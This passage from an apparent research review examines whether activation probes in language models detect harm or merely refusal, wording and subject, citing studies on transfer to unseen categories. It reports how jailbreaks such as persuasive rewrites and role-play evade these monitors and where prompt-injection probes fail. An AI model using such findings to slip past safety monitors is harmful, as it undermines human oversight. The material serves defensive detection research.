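| Harm labels with random errors | 20% | 90% |
| Harm labels wrong on half of the mismatched prompts | 5% | 50% |
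| Refusal records | 10% | 10% |

Random errors shrink the gap between the classes by the same proportion for both features, so with enough training data they don't change the direction that the probe learns. Errors concentrated on mismatched prompts do change it. If the labels follow harm on half of these prompts and refusal on the other half, they agree equally often with both signals, so they again don't determine which one the probe learns. In this example, labels that are 95% correct produce a much worse harm probe than labels that are 80% correct with random errors.

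The signal the probe learns therefore depends on the source of the labels and on the mismatched prompts, which are harmful prompts that the probed model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. Most prompts are not mismatched, so labels with high overall accuracy can still be wrong on many of the mismatched ones. Checking the labels on a sample of mismatched prompts would be more useful.

The last row of the table assumes that the smaller model and the probed model refuse the same prompts. If they make unrelated mistakes, the smaller model's refusals act more like harm labels with random errors, and a probe trained on them may still learn harm. Unrelated mistakes seem unlikely if both models learned to refuse from similar data, because they would then tend to miss the same kinds of harm.

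### Harm scores on mismatched prompts

Zhao's group tested a harm detector on real mismatched prompts. The detector flags a prompt if the harm score described earlier is positive. For this test, the group computed the harmful and harmless centres from 100 examples each. They compared the detector with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe:

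| Model | Refused harmless: harm score | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful: harm score | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

The figures are the percentages of prompts classified correctly. A detector that perfectly tracked refusal would misclassify all of these prompts, so the harm score clearly isn't just a refusal signal. But it is much more accurate on refused harmless prompts than on accepted harmful ones. On Qwen2, its accuracy on accepted harmful prompts is close to chance.

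Each column covers prompts of only one class, so a detector that leans towards "harmless" scores higher in one column and lower in the other. Averaging the two columns for the harm score removes this effect and gives 97% for Llama-2, 69% for Llama-3 and 73% for Qwen2, where guessing would give 50%. The score therefore carries information about harm in all three models, but it is far from reliable in Llama-3 and Qwen2. Some groups may also be very small, since the results for refused harmless prompts would fit 11 correct out of 14 in Llama-3 and 11 out of 12 in Qwen2.

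Style may also partly explain the results in the refused harmless column, because the refused harmless prompts are worded like the other XSTest questions in the harmless pool.

The results on accepted harmful prompts may be weaker because many of these prompts are less obviously harmful, which could also be why the chat models accepted them. Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of these prompts for Llama-2 and Llama-3, even though it doesn't read the chat model's activations and so can't be affected by its refusal signal. The weaker results therefore don't necessarily mean that the harm score partly reflects refusal.

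Zhao and colleagues report that the detector improved when they added more harmful examples to its training data, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench prompts that the models had accepted and SORRY-Bench prompts that the models had refused. Based on the two-feature example, we would expect the accepted prompts to help. But the accepted harmful prompts in the test set came mainly from SORRY-Bench, so the added SORRY-Bench prompts may have helped by making the training data more like the test data. The paper doesn't report the effect of each addition separately.

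Successful jailbreaks are also harmful prompts that the model accepts, and here the result depends on how the jailbreak changes the text:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Role-play template | Persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

A suffix leaves the harmful request intact and adds odd text after it, while a persuasive rewrite turns a one-line command into a paragraph about a topic such as education or research. The harm score caught at least 91% of the suffix attacks but only 42% to 75% of the rewrites. The rewrites may make the model judge the request as less harmful, or the score may depend partly on blunt wording, which the training examples contain and the rewrites remove.

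### Differences in wording between datasets

*False Sense of Security* argues that these probes learn mostly wording. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard linear or nearly linear classifier, on the last-layer activations at the last token in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and datasets when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

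The group then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets that they had left out. This table gives the range over the seven models:

| Harmful training set | Flagged in HarmBench (harmful) | Flagged in AdvBench (harmful) | Flagged in Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
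| ForbiddenQuestions | 0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% | 4.8% to 11.0% |

Probes on larger models did no better. The 0% result came from the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A threshold that was too high would lower both rates, but it wouldn't normally make the probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In these cases, the low detection rates probably arose because the probe's direction was wrong for the new data, not just because its threshold was badly placed.

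A simple explanation is that the probe learned the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands, so a probe could separate them well by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless. The same probe would classify most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, because they mostly contain commands, and it would flag any ordinary questions in Dolly as harmful.

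Two more of the paper's tests fit this explanation. First, probes on the first layer of three of the models reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the datasets they were trained on. The first layer does little more than represent the tokens, so the datasets must be easy to separate by surface features. Second, probes on base models, which have had no chat training, failed about as badly as probes on the chat versions. On Gemma-3-4B, detection on AdvBench was 33.1% for the base model and 34.2% for the chat model. Base models have had little training in refusal, so a refusal signal is unlikely to be the main thing these probes learned.

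The researchers also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences occur in a prompt. Their accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations exceeded 95%. These frequencies are therefore enough to separate the usual datasets, but the probes may not rely on them, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different information.

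### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

In a more direct test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts and on harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites as harmful.

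The paper interprets these results inconsistently. One passage says a probe that understood harm should have lower accuracy on the rewrites, which would make sense only if "accuracy" meant the share flagged as harmful. But the discussion of the next experiment treats low accuracy as evidence that the probes mistook harmless text for harmful text. The 63% to 92% range follows this second reading, which also fits the researchers' plot of the activations, where the rewrites lie close to the originals.

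Adding a third feature, for the style of the text, to the two-feature example suggests how strong the effect of form must be. If this feature has the same noise as the others and no mismatches in the training data, all three have a weight of 8. A harmless rewrite that the model would answer scores +8 for style and −16 for harm and refusal combined, so the probe would flag only about 12% of such rewrites. For the probe to flag most of them, either it must give style more weight than harm and refusal together, or the rewrites must still look partly harmful to the model. They might look partly harmful because some of them are strange. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggest changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

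In the next experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing as well, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the probes depend on instructional phrasing, which is likely. But the improvement doesn't show that the probes detect harmless content once the phrasing changes. They may label anything unlike their harmful training examples as harmless, as they did with most of HarmBench. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test this. If the probes labelled those harmless too, they would be detecting only the phrasing.

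The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The researchers attribute this result to trigger words such as "kill". The questions' form may also contribute, for the reason given above.

From these results, the researchers conclude that shallow pattern-learning is inherent to probing and not caused by their choice of model or classifier. They tried the first, middle and last layers and three types of classifier, and none solved the problem. Across the layers of three models, the probes detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. But every probe used the last token and was trained on harmful and harmless datasets that differ in style. A different classifier can't fix this, because any classifier trained on such data gets a high score by learning the style.

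The results therefore show what the probes learned from their training data, which isn't the same as what the activations contain. The paper provides some evidence that the models recognise harm. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, without labelled examples from which to learn each dataset's style. However, these datasets are also easy to separate by their words, and the researchers don't report asking the models about the harmless rewrites, which would have been a harder test.

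### Probes tested on matched prompts

Training a probe on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same words can test whether activations carry a harm signal beyond wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones containing the same alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained the probes on activations from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, averaged over the last eight tokens. For each test, Tsatsos left one kind of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart out of training.

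The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that used only the text reached 0.728, so word choice can't account for everything the probes learned. Refusal is also an unlikely explanation because these were base models. However, Tsatsos cites evidence that base models sometimes refuse, and didn't measure how these models behaved.

The advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. XSTest may encourage this, because the prompts in each pair share words but often differ in subject. A question about ending a Python process, for example, is about computing, so a probe can pass XSTest by recognising dangerous subjects without recognising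 harmful requests.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this distinction with 450 pairs of requests on the same subject. A harmful request might ask for help deploying malware, while its harmless counterpart asks for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The probes used the difference in means between AdvBench and Alpaca, with the largest value of each activation over the prompt's tokens. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to the pairs. These are the results for five models on the main set of 70 pairs:

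| Measure | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC, AdvBench against harmless XSTest prompts | 0.996 to 0.999 |
| AUROC, matched requests | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 82.9% to 92.9% |
| Harmful matched requests flagged | 94.3% to 100% |
| Harmless matched requests flagged | 68.6% to 98.6% |

The probes flagged nearly all the harmful requests, but also most of the harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

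The harmful request still scored higher in most pairs, so the probes contained some information about harm beyond the subject. But the subject also had a large effect on both scores in a pair. For example, suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, while those about fraud score 6 and 4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. Even after a new threshold was chosen on some of the pairs, the average of the two error rates on the remaining pairs was 23% to 33%.

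The probes seem to have made these errors because they learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which AdvBench covers and Alpaca mostly doesn't. Refusal probably isn't the cause. The Llama model and one of the Qwen models were versions that their publishers had altered after training to weaken refusal, and the Llama probe still had almost the highest possible rate of false alarms.

Schwarz's probes also rarely flagged harmless XSTest questions, whereas those in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of them. The two studies used different training data, layers and ways of combining tokens, any of which may explain the difference. Probes can therefore produce few false alarms on XSTest, but that doesn't make them reliable, since Schwarz's probes still failed on harmless requests about harmful subjects.

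Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched requests themselves recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the original training data. A text-only classifier also lost accuracy between AdvBench and Alpaca and the matched requests, as expected if the problem lay in the data rather than in the use of activations.

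Research on prompt injection gives a clearer comparison of training data. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added harmless examples that closely matched the attacks to the training data. On harmless copies of attacked conversations, the median false-alarm rate fell from 80% for a standard probe to 17%. On other harmless text that resembled an attack, it fell from 98% to 11%. The paper's improved classifier still flagged most of these harmless examples when trained on the standard data, so the drop in false alarms came from the new examples. All the probes had an AUROC near 1.00 on the standard evaluation, so it would not have revealed any difference between them.

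Google trains its probes for Gemini models on similar examples. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the training data include synthetic conversations about security that imitate multi-turn attacks but never become malicious. These examples should make a probe less likely to flag a conversation just because it is about security.

However, matched text doesn't separate harm from refusal. As with Park and colleagues' pairs, the two signals still agree on all the training data if the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. To isolate harm, a training set would need matched wording and subjects, as well as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

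### Asking the model to classify the prompt

The models in *False Sense of Security* classified prompts well when the researchers asked them to. This suggests another way to improve a probe, which is to add a request for a classification after the user's text and read the activations at the end of that request. David and Fomin (2026), who both work for the security company Zenity, tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They trained probes on 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, leaving out one at a time for testing.

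Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the probes' AUROC on the left-out datasets by 3.8 percentage points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma. The gain was only 0.6 points on Qwen, where the probes already scored close to the maximum.

The question may give the probe a clearer signal for some reason other than making the model judge harm. David and Fomin also tried asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, and this worked about as well, with gains of 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. An instruction to read the message carefully had little effect on either model. An unrelated fact about the ocean did not help on Llama but raised Gemma's AUROC by 1.3 points, so some of the gain on Gemma may come from adding any text at all.

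The improvement on Llama therefore comes mostly from asking for a classification, whether or not the question mentions harm. Naming the real classes helped the probes catch more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though the authors describe that measurement as noisy. They don't claim that the probes detect true harmfulness. Asking for an arbitrary label could make several differences between prompts easier for a probe to detect, including subject, style and whether the model is about to refuse. Comparing the gains on harmful prompts that the model accepts with the gains on those it refuses would help show which of these differences the probe uses.

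## Do harm probes and refusal probes work on unseen harm categories?

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a direct test in an appendix, where they ran Latent Guard on harmful text sorted by category. Latent Guard is their name for the harm-score detector from the last section. It flags a prompt if its harm score is above zero, which means the prompt is closer to the centre of 100 harmful examples than to the centre of 100 harmless ones. They did not tune this threshold on new data.

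The test used a dataset that OpenAI published for evaluating content filters, which has eight categories of harmful text. Zhao's group ran Latent Guard once with its original examples and once after adding a few dozen harmful examples from the new dataset. The table gives the share of harmful text that it flagged in four of the categories, with Llama Guard 3 for comparison:

| Category | Qwen2, original examples | Qwen2, examples added | Llama-2, original examples | Llama-2, examples added | Llama Guard 3 |
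|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 21.5% | 94.1% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| Hate | 39.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| Self-harm | 50.9% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 72.5% |
| Harassment | 34.2% | 94.7% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 51.3% |

The Llama-3 version gave similar results to the Qwen2 version, flagging 25% to 53% of the text in each category at first and 83% to 96% after the examples were added. At face value, a harm probe on Qwen2 or Llama-3 misses most harmful text from an unseen category, and adding a few dozen examples fixes the problem.

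### What was new in the moderation test

However, the categories may not have been unseen. Latent Guard's harmful examples came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. JailbreakBench includes prompts about sexual content and harassment, some of which Howard and colleagues use as test cases, and SORRY-Bench covers a wide range of harms. A sample of 100 from this pool would probably contain a few prompts from the categories in the table.

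The form of the text was certainly new, because Latent Guard's examples are mostly requests, while much of the moderation set makes no clear request. In the hate category, the Qwen2 version gave its lowest harm score to an antisemitic passage about capitalism and its highest to a rant wishing for a natural disaster to kill atheists, and neither passage gives a model a task.

The group also does not make clear which examples it added. It mentions 50 from the sexual category, which could mean that each category received its own examples or that the sexual ones were used for all eight. The percentages for graphic violence are consistent with a set of only 24 texts, which suggests that this category was too small to supply 50. If the sexual examples were used for all eight, detection of self-harm on Qwen2 rose from 50.9% to 92.1% with no new examples of self-harm. The original failure would then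 have come mostly from the unfamiliar dataset rather than from unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### A wrong direction or a wrong threshold

The results on the moderation set cover only harmful text, so they can't show whether Latent Guard's direction failed or its threshold was just too high. Suppose it flags 21.5% of the harmful text. If it also flags 21.5% of harmless text from the same source, it doesn't separate the two, and no other threshold would help. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless text, the direction works well. Its AUROC would be about 0.95 if both sets of scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, and a lower threshold would catch most of the harmful text.

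A change of dataset can easily upset the threshold alone. Cosine similarity ignores length, so Latent Guard's score in one layer is

$$s(h) = \hat{h}^\top\big(\hat{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \hat{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

where the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. If every text in a new dataset differs from the training prompts by the same shift $\delta$ in $\hat{h}$, every score changes by $\delta^\top(\hat{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \hat{\mu}_{\text{harmless}})$. The ranking stays the same, but the share of texts above zero can rise or fall sharply.

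Adding examples moves the harmful centre towards the new dataset. If 50 examples are added to the original 100, they make up a third of the new centre. Any text that resembles them in form then scores higher, whether or not it is harmful. So false alarms may have risen along with detection.

### Why Llama-2 appeared to transfer better

Without added examples, the Llama-2 version flagged 80% to 94% of the text in every category. Zhao's group suggests this is because Llama-2's harm directions are more alike across categories than those of the other two models, so an unfamiliar harm is less likely to be far from the harmful centre. The idealised model of shared and residual parts predicts the same thing.

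A simpler explanation is that the Llama-2 version flags more of everything. The group also tested Latent Guard on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and reported its accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts separately. The Llama-2 version classified only 35.3% of the safe prompts correctly. Reading each pair of error rates as one point on a curve gives a rough AUROC, again assuming bell-shaped scores of equal spread:

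| Detector | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, Llama-2 | 64.7% | 72.7% | 0.56 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 19.9% | 34.0% | 0.62 |
| Latent Guard, Llama-3 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 47.2% | 0.83 |

The Llama-2 version caught the most unsafe prompts but was the worst at separating them from safe ones, and all three versions did only slightly better than guessing. If the Llama-2 version flags harmless moderation text as often as it flags safe ToxicChat prompts, it could have achieved most of its apparent success on the moderation set without recognizing harm. The rate at which it flags safe text could differ between the two datasets, so the ToxicChat results don't refute the group's explanation. But they do remove the main reason to believe that Llama-2's harm signal transfers better.

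### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's tests on left-out datasets are stricter, though they involve new sources and not new harms. The drop in AUROC reported earlier for Llama-3.1-8B also appeared in three other models, and it was larger in two of them:

| Model | Familiar datasets | Left-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
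| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Part of each gap may come from score shifts between probes rather than worse ranking by each probe. Most of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed on them separately. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, though a different probe had scored each dataset. If one probe scores everything lower than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both probes' directions separate malicious from harmless prompts well.

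Thresholds did not carry over. The best threshold for a single left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all datasets together, the best was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5, which means many malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources scored close to zero. Tsatsos likewise found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and recommends that anyone deploying such a probe recalibrate it on their own data.

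Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left each one out of the training data in turn, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. A larger model helped little: a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 caught 45.5% or 51.7% of HarmBench, depending on the layer. AdvBench stayed in the training data when HarmBench was the test set, and the two probably share many kinds of harm. The 8B probe can therefore apparently miss more than half of the harmful requests from a new source, even when the kinds of harm are familiar.

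Fomin then left out AdvBench and HarmBench together. Accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while leaving out both jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy by only one point. When AdvBench and HarmBench were left out, the training data still held jailbreaks, which often put a harmful request inside a role-play. In one example from the training collection, a fictional bot wants to know how to produce botulinum toxin. Their removal therefore took most of the plainly worded harmful requests out of training but left many of the harms, so the drop isn't clear evidence of failure on an unseen harm category.

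Seven standard remedies, such as rebalancing the datasets or removing the directions that identify which dataset a prompt came from, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Accuracy fell when Fomin removed those directions, which suggests that the features that identify a prompt's source overlap with those that indicate malicious intent.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with an interest in how detectors compare. But the main result is unfavorable to the kind of probe Fomin studies, and so is one of the comparisons with existing products. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the Llama probe caught 63.9% of harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4%. Llama Guard has the advantage of a large training set, which Zhao's group suspects contains examples similar to common test prompts.

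### An instruction to classify the prompt

David and Fomin used the same kind of test. The average gain of up to about 4 points from asking the model to classify the input, described in the last section, hides larger gains on HarmBench, where the probes had more room to improve:

| Model | HarmBench AUROC, no instruction | With instruction | Caught at 1% false alarms, no instruction | With instruction |
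|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.911 | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.891 | 0.927 | 31.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.851 | 0.921 | 16.8% | 62.0% |

For this table, David and Fomin ranked HarmBench prompts against one fixed pool of harmless prompts. On Llama without the instruction, AdvBench scored 0.983 by the same measure and HarmBench scored 0.809. The probe therefore detects HarmBench poorly partly because it ranks the prompts poorly, and changing the threshold would not fix the ranking.

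On Llama, the version with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" raised the HarmBench AUROC almost as much, to 0.900, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell to 4.5%. A detector can therefore get worse in practical use even when its AUROC rises substantially.

David and Fomin also tested whether a direction computed from some sources of attacks can distinguish another source's attacks from harmless prompts. They left out one source, computed the difference in means from the others and measured its AUROC on the missing source. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.74 without an instruction and about 0.93 with one. The directions from different sources were nearly perpendicular without an instruction, with an average cosine of 0.18, but the average was 0.90 with an instruction to classify.

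This is the largest improvement in transfer in the study, but any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, had much the same effect as the instruction to classify. Added text may help because the probe then reads the same final token on every prompt, whereas the user's own text can end in any way. The benefit to a real detector was also smaller than the jump from 0.74 suggests, because Gemma's trained probes already averaged 0.92 on left-out datasets without any instruction and gained only 3.2 points from the instruction to classify. On Llama and Qwen, the difference in means already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without added text.

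The nine malicious datasets in the study mix harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A direction that transfers from one dataset to another works on data from a different source, and often on a different attack method, but it may not have been tested on a new kind of harm.

### Probes under deployment conditions

Probes built for real use fail in similar ways, even when the kind of harm stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers only cyber attacks, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on conditions absent from training, such as very long prompts and known jailbreaks. Existing probe designs did badly on the long prompts.

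Part of the difficulty comes from how a probe combines token scores. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 3, sits in a prompt of 5,000 tokens whose other tokens score −1. The average score is 3 for the request alone but −0.96 for the whole prompt, so a probe that averages over tokens would miss the request. A probe that uses the highest token score would still give 3, but longer harmless prompts would also be more likely to contain a high-scoring token. The researchers' new designs, which use maxima or short sliding windows, handled long prompts better but only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. They concluded that broad generalisation also requires varied training data.

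They also used a language model to classify the prompts whose probe scores were uncertain. The language model handled fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. This could also help with unseen harms, but only if their probe scores are uncertain, because a harmful prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the language model.

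McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes for a broader concept, "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. A harmless request for medical advice therefore counts. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B with conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental-health conversations and prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

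The researchers' best probe design ranked cases well on the outside datasets used for development, with an average AUROC above 0.95. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the test data, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The test may also be easier than real use, because GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets, and the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

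McKenzie's group noticeably improved its probes by adding just 32 examples from the target dataset. The group measured the improvement with AUROC, so it can't come merely from flagging more prompts. Latent Guard also improved with about 50 examples. A designer who has a few dozen examples of a new harm can therefore easily improve a probe, but this doesn't help with a harm that nobody has anticipated.

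### Tests of refusal probes

A refusal probe can succeed on a new harm category by predicting which of its prompts the model will refuse or by detecting which are harmful. Refusal directions are similar across categories, so there is reason to expect refusal probes to predict refusals in a new one, but there is little direct evidence that they do either.

The design in *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) comes closest to leaving out a harm category. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a request will lead to a refusal. To reduce differences in wording, they first had a language model rewrite refusable requests in the style of ordinary ones, and ordinary requests in the style of refusable ones. They then split the data by clusters of similar prompts, so that a test prompt should have no near-copy in the training data. But a cluster can be much narrower than a harm category. For example,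 requests about credit-card fraud could be in the training data and requests about tax fraud in the test data, so fraud would not be an unseen category.

Other refusal probes can't separate recognizing harm from refusing. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) dropped every harmful training prompt that the model answered and every harmless one that it refused, so harm and refusal agreed on all the remaining prompts. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a harm probe and a refusal probe with the same split and settings, but labelled a harmful question as not harmful if a refusal followed it, so the harm labels depend partly on refusal. The harm probe's test accuracy of 91.12% is for all the data together, so it doesn't show how well the probe works on a harm category left out of training.

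None of these studies trains a harm probe and a refusal probe on the same harm categories and tests both on the same held-out categories, and there appears to be no published study that does. Testing each of the 55 existing probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* on the other 54 subcategories would show which harms carry over to which. The paper reports high accuracies for each probe on its own subcategory, but these are based on little data. Each probe has ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, with a tenth of the data used for testing. Splitting the data by prompt would leave two test prompts per probe, while splitting it by token could put parts of the same prompt in both the training and test data.

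A comparison would also need to separate the effect of token position from the effect of the training labels. Howard's group used only harmful prompts to train classifiers to tell ten harm categories apart at the last prompt token. Their AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. A probe trained at this token can therefore learn category-specific features as well as a common refusal signal, and the category-specific features may not transfer to unseen categories.

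### Indirect evidence from token position

Fomin's tests offer a hint about how refusal affects transfer. Every probe had labels for malicious and harmless prompts, but Fomin read the activations at two positions. One was the marker that closes the user's turn, just after the last instruction token, and the other was the last prompt token, where refusal is clearest. These are the results on left-out datasets for the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

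| Left-out dataset | Marker closing the user's turn | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| BIPIA (instructions hidden mostly in emails, code or tables) | 63.1% | 63.3% |

Probing at the last prompt token worked better for harmful requests and much worse for LLMail. The two positions differed by at most 2 points on the five harmless datasets, so the later position's advantage did not come from flagging more prompts overall. A refusal signal at the last prompt token would explain this pattern. Llama probably refuses many direct requests for harmful help, which would make them easy to detect there, while an email with a hidden instruction may not trigger a refusal.

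Fomin didn't report how often the model refused each dataset, and BIPIA shows no difference between the positions, so other explanations are possible. For example, the last prompt token could suit short requests better than long emails. Testing refused and answered HarmBench prompts separately would settle the question for harmful requests.

### How refusal rates limit a refusal probe

The earlier privacy example, in which a refusal detector reached an AUROC of only 0.6, has a general form. Let $\rho$ be the share of a new category's harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $\varphi$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. If the probe's score reveals only whether the model will refuse, its AUROC for harm is

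$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \rho - \varphi)$$

A probe that predicted every refusal correctly would score between 0.65 and 0.90 at the refusal rates of the 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested. Those rates combine all categories, so the probe would score lower on a category whose requests a model seldom refuses.

A harm probe has a different weakness, which is that its direction fits a new category less well. Suppose a category's own harm direction separates harmful from harmless prompts by three standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.98. In the idealised model with a cosine of 0.6 between categories, a harm probe trained on ten other categories keeps 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of 0.94. A perfect refusal probe matches this only if the language model's refusal rate is 89 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A harm probe trained on a single category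 keeps 60% of the gap and scores 0.90, which a perfect refusal probe matches with a difference of 80 points.

The three standard deviations are invented, and real activations are noisier and less regular. Still, the calculation shows that either probe can do better, depending on the category. The refusal probe may do better on a harm the model refuses almost every time, and its threshold should carry over more easily because refused prompts look alike across categories. The similarity of refusal directions doesn't help on a harm the model usually answers.

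The formula treats refusal as all or nothing, but a refusal probe gives graded scores. A harmful request that the model almost refuses could still score above ordinary harmless prompts, which would raise the AUROC. How often this happens in a category the model rarely refuses is an open question.

Detecting refused prompts is also less useful for a safeguard, because the model already declines to help with them. It is more useful to detect harmful prompts that the model would answer, and a harm probe could catch some of these even if its direction is imperfect.

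## Which signal does fine-tuning change, and does the change reach unseen categories?

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can alter how strongly the model registers harm, how readily it refuses, or how much its refusal depends on the harm. These changes could carry over differently to kinds of harm absent from training. For example, a model that learns to refuse more readily may refuse requests involving new kinds of harm, but it may also refuse more harmless requests.

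### What post-training adds to a base model

Developers pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then post-train this base model into a chat model. OLMo-3-7B's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. Its developer, Ai2, publishes intermediate versions, and Reblitz-Richardson compared 25 of them from pretraining and post-training.

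The moral subspace from the swap experiments formed early in pretraining. Its cosine with its final pretrained form was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40°, lowering the cosine to 0.757. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely moved the subspace further.

The refusal direction changed much more. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor direction in the base model from the same contrast between requests, and its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. This is still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions stayed below 0.07. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical. The precursor also didn't move towards the refusal direction late in pretraining, as the cosine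 stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints.

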